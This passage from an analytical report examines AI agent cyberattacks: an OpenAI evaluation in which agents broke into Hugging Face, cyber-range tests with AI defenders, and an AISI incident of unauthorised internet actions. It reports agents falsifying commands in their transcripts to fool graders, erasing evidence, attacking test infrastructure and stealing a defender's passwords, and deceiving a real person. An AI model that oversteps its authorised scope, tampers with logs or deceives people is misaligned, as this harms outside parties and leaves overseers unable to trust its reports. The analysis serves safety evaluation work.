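| METR | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report |
| Swarm traces | Public information | Misses whatever left no public trace |
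| HiddenLayer | More than 500 files from public repositories | Misses whatever the agents stored elsewhere |

Breached.company, a security news site, corrects early reports, including its own, that described a single agent. It also counts four independent accounts, including one from JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, and says their forensic findings agree. But some of this agreement is not fully independent. Although METR took no payment, the extent of the break-in was outside its agreed scope, and it relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for technical details of the attack. Its report therefore can't confirm the 41 workers or the four repositories. The report is far better evidence of what the agents said to one another and why they took part.

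Where the records are separate, they mostly agree. Hugging Face's reconstruction shows a spike in activity on 11 July, and METR's count of messages peaks on the same day. But Hugging Face's first recovered action, which its replay places in the third-party sandbox, came six hours before OpenAI's earliest record of agents running code there. The earlier actions may have been attempts that OpenAI's table leaves out, and the gap doesn't affect the figures for reach.

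The agents' transcripts are not fully reliable. Because agents expected the scoring system to read their transcripts, they developed ways to falsify the commands or results recorded in them. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases it identified were obvious small-scale tests, but it points out that more skilful tampering would be harder to find. Agents also tried to edit earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success.

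OpenAI, by contrast, states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts it gave METR. Otherwise they conflict, and METR's is more convincing because it describes a specific command whose recorded output was false. Anyone using an agent's transcript to measure its reach should check it against logs on machines the agent couldn't control.

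Another weakness was METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR's three investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model use. METR caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR found no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. Hugging Face also used a language model for its reconstruction. It chose GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, because the safety filters of the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work.

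Swarm traces reports that some agents also tried to erase evidence of their actions. The public investigations are useful because OpenAI didn't select their evidence, and the Swarm traces dataset is public, so others can check the findings.

### New capability or failed isolation

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and a critical shift in security. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also contrasts it with earlier attacks, in which people ran the operation and used AI to write code or phishing emails. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "really impressive cyberoffense work" in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) considers the attack very sophisticated.

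Others are less impressed. The security company Vectra AI argues that the attack was not the novel part of the incident, though it sells detection products and so benefits if customers believe existing tools can handle attacks by agents. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach asks readers to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

There is a strong case that the intrusion was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential and let them all use one server with a route to the outside. It received two alerts and restarted the evaluation. On 19 July, agents gained control of one of its machines through a flaw that was already public. Hugging Face's users had left working credentials where anyone could find them. Security teams have known for decades how to prevent each of these failures, and OpenAI concludes that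 basics such as isolation and limited permissions remain as important as ever.

The agents' skill also contributed to the intrusion, along with the ordinary failures. The agents found several flaws in the package server that its developer hadn't known about. When OpenAI fixed the first route to administrator access, the agents found others within days. A weaker model in the same badly isolated environment might have found the message board and got no further. GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked in the same environment, offers a partial comparison. One of its agents repeated a break-in that another agent had already worked out, but Hugging Face's systems then blocked its attempts to go further, whereas the research model's agents did get further.

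That comparison is confounded because the research model had been in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that this model's tendency to probe its surroundings grew during training, which sometimes rewarded it for doing so. The failure to isolate agents in May may therefore have helped teach the model the behaviour that caused the July break-in. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to run models of different ability in the same environment, and the same model in environments with different weaknesses, neither of which happened in the incident.

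An organisation that fixes the ordinary failures removes most of the routes these agents used, whether or not the agents were doing something new. The claim of new capability mainly affects how quickly the organisation has to act, because an intruder that can find unknown flaws in days leaves little time between a first alert and a serious breach.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks and the messages between agents. That combination may well be rare, but the individual parts are less rare. METR notes that agents in other incidents have also set up improvised message boards, as happened in the UK institute's July 2026 incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Like the promptware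 catalogue, this count can't be used to calculate a rate.

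## How closely test conditions match real ones

The Hugging Face intrusion happened on a working network, but most of the evidence about spread comes from tests, and every test simplifies something. Depending on the simplification, an attacker may look more or less dangerous than it would be in an office. Readers can't assume these errors cancel out, because nobody has measured the size of most of them.

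### When somebody defends the network

AISI's early ranges had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. That makes an attack look easier than it would be at a company whose staff disconnect suspicious machines. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, argues that tests of offensive ability should include active defenders. Zero Energy had attack-detection software, but Zorz notes that neither people nor an AI system responded to what the software found.

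*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what difference a defender makes. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked several simulated networks, first unopposed and then against a second AI agent that defended them. The attacker began with little more than an address. The defender had a map of the network and the administrators' passwords, and could read logs, block connections, stop programs and change passwords.

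Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source platform. Each run lasted an hour. The machines held "flags", markers that an attacker can collect only by getting into the machines. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
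| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine did little, because the attacker used a similar one next to it. On the larger network, defenders held the attacker to zero flags by making every machine refuse incoming connections by default, which left all the servers unreachable. In a real company, this would also lock out staff and customers. The test network had neither, and the score counted only flags, so defenders lost nothing by blocking legitimate use. These results therefore overstate what a defender could achieve on a network that people are using.

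The team also used two larger, unpublished networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government clients. In these networks, the team counted the machines the attacker fully controlled and gave the defender a 30-minute head start.

| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| One company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
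| One company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| One company | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None, four sessions | About 48 h in total | 3, 8, 3 and 16 |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

(The 16 includes machines outside the original list of 15.)

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that on the company network the Opus defender cut the number of machines taken over from 11 to 6 and tripled the time the attack took. But the first undefended run also ended at 6, after several workstations crashed. With only one defended run and two undefended runs that differ this much, the lower count is weak evidence that the defender helped. The longer time is somewhat better evidence. The attacker still took over the domain, because the defender had changed the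 staff's passwords but left factory passwords on the monitoring system, whose records contained one of the new staff passwords.

On the network of two organisations, the attacker reached no machines when either defender was present. Without a defender, it took about 48 hours of work to reach its full total of 16 machines, and its first session, which lasted just over four hours, reached only three. Because the defended runs were shorter, a fair comparison is closer to three machines against zero than to 16 against zero. One of the defenders, alias2-mini, also contributed little to its result, since it put its firewall rules on its own machine and never detected the attack. The network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out.

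According to the paper's abstract, defending agents reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. The upper figure matches 6 machines divided by the 11 from the better undefended session. These figures leave out what the attacker captured against weaker defences, which was 4 of 6 flags, 18 to 21 of 30 flags and 11 of 13 machines. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and others for CYBER RANGES, so they have an interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders. Their data support the narrower claim that a defender who controls the whole network can make a large difference, while a badly directed one may make none.

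Detecting the attack sooner did not help much. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours, but alias2-mini lost nearly twice as many machines. Human defenders can also fail to use an early warning, as the government-services organisation did in CISA's paired tests.

Leaving defenders out of a test therefore distorts the result more when the real network is well defended. An attacker would probably do worse against a bank whose staff watch its network all night than it did on AISI's early ranges. The accounting firm has forty employees and perhaps nobody watching after six o'clock, so a range without a defender may be fairly realistic for it.

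### Planted weaknesses

AISI says experts built its early ranges by arranging vulnerabilities into chains, with the attacker starting with access to the network. Such a range always has a complete route through it, which a model can eventually find if it keeps trying. A real network may have no such route, so planted weaknesses make success rates higher than they would be on real networks.

Pointing an agent at the right place also saves it a lot of work. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents that had to search a wider area without a defined entry point still found several flags, but each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as in tests with a single target. The agents jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, while a human tester concentrated on promising leads. The increase is moderate, and a price of $1 to $10 per success is unlikely to deter an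 attacker.

Zero Energy is the best reply to this objection, because AISI planted no route and two models still got through. But two other compromises by its designers made the attack easier than it would be on a fully updated network with every protection on. According to Zorz, they turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly on the virtual machines they used. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

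Another difference favours the defender. Zero Energy had none of the old equipment and forgotten settings that build up in a real organisation, such as the old server that ARTEMIS got into at the university. The range also had no cloud services for managing logins, although most organisations now rely on them. This could affect the result either way, because a cloud service removes some weaknesses and adds others.

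Designers also tend to start each run with a clean network. RAND observed one model using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that has only partly cleaned up after an intrusion could therefore be easier to attack than a freshly restored test network.

### Quiet networks

Most test ranges have little ordinary traffic, which affects the defender's results more than the attacker's. The intruder's login may be the only one in an hour, whereas on a busy network the defender would have to pick it out from thousands.

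Suppose the accounting firm's systems record 10,000 ordinary logins a week, and its detection software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. The software also flags 90 per cent of an intruder's logins, and the intruder makes five. Staff would get about 100 false alarms and 4 or 5 real ones, so only about 4 per cent of the alerts would be real. On a test range with no ordinary logins, the same software would look excellent, because every alert would be real.

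False alarms seem to have affected detection in CISA's tests. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that thousands of them buried the real alarms at the organisation that never responded. CISA's team eventually read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also set off thousands of alerts with their scanning and password guessing, even though the researchers had told them to work quietly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they are. A hijacked invoice agent would be harder to spot because it logs in to the mailbox and the shared drive all day as part of its job.

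In a test range without simulated users, the attacker has no one to deceive, and no one might leave a password in a shared folder. Tests on these ranges therefore underestimate attacks that depend on people. They also overestimate how easily a defender would notice other attacks, because there is little ordinary traffic to hide them. Tests on working networks have real traffic, but their rules usually forbid deceiving staff.

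### Orders, safeguards and budgets

In nearly all the network tests, somebody told the model to attack. This is realistic for an attacker who runs their own model, but it probably overstates the success rate of a hijacked or misaligned agent, which might ignore the planted text, refuse halfway or never attempt an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking models also sometimes stopped during long sessions to wait for instructions, and a researcher sent the message "continue", which nobody would do for a hijacked agent.

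Testers often switch off the developers' safeguards, so the scores overstate what a criminal with an ordinary account could do, but not what someone running a downloadable model without filters could do. Agents inside an AI company's own research systems may normally run without filters, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

A test's token or time budget can lead to overestimates or underestimates of how far an agent could spread. Models on "The Last Ones" were still improving when they reached AISI's token limit, and the hour-long limit on the MHBench networks could have hidden a similar improvement. The company network shows that an attacker who captures no flags in the first hour might capture some in the fifth.

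Unlike a model the attacker rents, a hijacked agent runs at its owner's expense. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. That is little to someone renting the model, but if the accounting firm's agent normally costs a few dollars a day, the bill could reveal the attack. The firm might also have set a spending limit that would stop the attack. Tests with large budgets therefore overstate what an attacker could do through the agent's own model, unless the attacker uses the agent only to get a program running and then switches to a model of their own.

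### Published solutions

Models can also score well by looking up the answers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their attacker on Dante, a practice network of 15 machines and 27 flags run by the training company Hack The Box. A team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 flags, the highest score on that network, but the researchers found that the agents had retrieved solutions published online. They could verify only 14 of the flags as captured without those solutions, so they discarded the other five.

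The correction also changed the study's conclusion. A single Opus 4.6 agent had also captured 14 flags, as had a group of agents that worked separately, so there was no verified difference between these results and those of the agents that could talk to one another. Without the check, agents would have appeared to do better when they could communicate.

Published solutions make a model look more capable than it would be against a company whose network nobody has written about. Looking up known flaws in a product is fair, since a criminal would do the same, but looking up a guide to the exact network under test is cheating. The researchers added a rule against cheating to the agents' instructions, and they also argue for cutting off access to solutions or tracing where each answer came from. Cutting off access doesn't help if the solution was in the model's training data. Unpublished networks,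 like the two from CYBER RANGES, avoid more of the problem, but other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

Technical failures on Dante distorted results the other way. Eight of ten runs with a single agent using the older Claude Opus 4.5 ended early, with one flag or none, after connections dropped or tools hung. An average over all ten would have reflected these failures more than the model's ability.

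### Agents that went outside the intended targets

When the intended targets in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* resisted attack, the attacking agents went after the platform that hosted the range, its management network and the defender's machine. In one run, the attacking agent read the defender's instructions on a computer the two shared, found the administrators' passwords there and bypassed the defences. The researchers then wrote explicit limits into the attackers' instructions and put attacker and defender on separate machines.

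This behaviour can ruin a measurement, because an agent that gets passwords from the test equipment hasn't shown that it could get them from a company. But it also resembles what a determined intruder would do, since real attackers don't limit themselves to intended targets either. In this study the behaviour stayed inside the researchers' equipment, but agents at AISI went further three months later.

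### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything to reach it.

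| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3 per cent of those with GPT-5.6 Sol, but these percentages don't reliably indicate how often either model would do this again. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It also left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs were not independent, because what happened in one made the same behaviour more likely in others, as with the message board at OpenAI.

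On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. By comparison, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its evaluation on 19 July. Later on 28 July, AISI disabled access to the models for all users, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

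The response was quick, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had nothing in place to monitor the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says only people's vigilance prevented it in several cases. A person outside AISI refused to approve the most serious attempt. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this sequence its clearest example so far of an agent persistently trying to deceive a real person without being told to.

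AISI gives several reasons why agents went outside the task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, much like the unsolvable tasks that OpenAI's agents worked on. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went outside the task. The agents also had no instructions about what they must not do online, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training did not need them.

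Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. This is a fair criticism of the setup, but many agents with the same setup kept to the task. None of the 44 runs with the other five models produced an unsanctioned action, though with so few runs the true rate of such actions for these models could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

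AISI also can't say whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. This matters when applying the incident to an office, because an agent that knew and carried on may be more likely to misbehave in a bookkeeper's mailbox than one that thought everything on its network was part of an exercise. In August, AISI said it was arranging for METR to review the incident.

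### Why realism makes a test more dangerous

AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Removing that access makes a test less realistic, and the test may underestimate an agent that can't download a tool it needs. But an agent with internet access can also act against people who never agreed to take part, so the tester has to rely on the agent's restraint.

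The problem gets worse as models improve, because a strong model with an open connection might succeed at what it tries, while a weak one will probably fail. Strong models are also the ones for which a company most needs a realistic result. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

The obvious precautions all change what the test measures. If the instructions forbid deceiving people, the score no longer covers an attacker who would deceive them. A monitor that stops any suspicious-looking run may end some that would have stayed within the rules, leaving those runs without a final result. Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites probably changes the test least, since the agent can still get common tools, but the tester has to guess in advance which tools it will need.

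AISI chose safety over some realism after the incident. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and that most evaluation work could resume. The voluntary US guidance that Johnson describes also urges developers to harden their sandboxes. Range scores from before and after such changes may not be comparable, because the new controls may lower a model's score by leaving it fewer resources to use.

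The most realistic test for the accounting firm would use its real invoice agent, mailbox and bank connection, but a mistake in that test would also do the most damage. Testing away from live systems avoids that risk but leaves some uncertainty about how far a hijacked agent could spread.

### Between the hijack and the network

Even a perfectly realistic version of either main kind of test would leave out part of the attack. A hijacking test measures whether planted text can make an agent do something harmful, and ends once it does. A network test measures how far a model can get when it is already willing to attack. The earlier example multiplied the two success rates, for a message that works one time in ten and a model that crosses the network in half its runs. That doesn't fill the gap, because neither test measures whether a hijacked agent would go on to spread through the network.

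One obstacle is that attackers start the second test in a much stronger position than they reach in the first. The first test can end with an agent having sent a single bad email, while AISI's attackers started with a machine full of attack tools.

Even if every hijack led to a suitable starting point, multiplying the average rates would still be wrong if easily hijacked agents differ from the rest in how far an attack can spread from them. For example, a supplier might sell an invoice agent to equal numbers of careless and careful firms. The careless firms let it read all incoming mail unfiltered and also give it access to everything.

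| Firms | Message hijacks the agent | Attack then spreads | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 18% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Careful | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | 10% | 50% | 8.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 10 per cent of 50 per cent, or 5 per cent. The true figure is 8.2 per cent, because hijacks happen mostly at firms where an attack spreads easily.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the firms are all alike, but half of them run the agent on a cheap model and half on an advanced one. Planted text hijacks the cheap model 18 per cent of the time, but the hijacked agent usually gets lost and spreads in only 10 per cent of cases. The advanced model is hijacked only 2 per cent of the time, but then spreads in 90 per cent of cases. The averages are again 10 and 50 per cent, but the agent is hijacked and then spreads in only 1.8 per cent of attempts.

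In general, if h is the chance of a hijack and s the chance that the attack then spreads,

average of (h × s) = (average of h) × (average of s) + covariance of h and s.

The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. It is +3.2 percentage points in the first example and −3.2 in the second. Multiplying the average chances is correct only if the covariance is zero. Hijacking tests and network tests use different agents on different systems, so the covariance can't be estimated from their published averages.

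If an attacker sends each firm 20 messages, and each message has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed at about 64 per cent of firms. In the first example, the attacker would succeed at about 97 per cent of the careless firms and 4 per cent of the careful ones, or roughly half overall. The simple calculation therefore underestimates the attacker's success rate with one message and overestimates it with 20.

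The second rate in these examples also has to be measured on hijacked agents, because they could do better or worse than the willing models used in network tests.

None of the tests described so far measures both stages on an ordinary office network and reports how often each one succeeds. Zha and Wang's worm comes closest, because it hijacked agents and spread between them in the same run. However, they don't give the number of attempts, and the worm passed between agents rather than through a company's machines. Costello's attack on ServiceNow also went from planted text to restricted records, but it has no reported success rate either. If a firm knows only that one message in ten hijacks its agent, the share of messages that would lead to a wider intrusion could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. Narrowing that range would require data on what hijacked agents go on to do.
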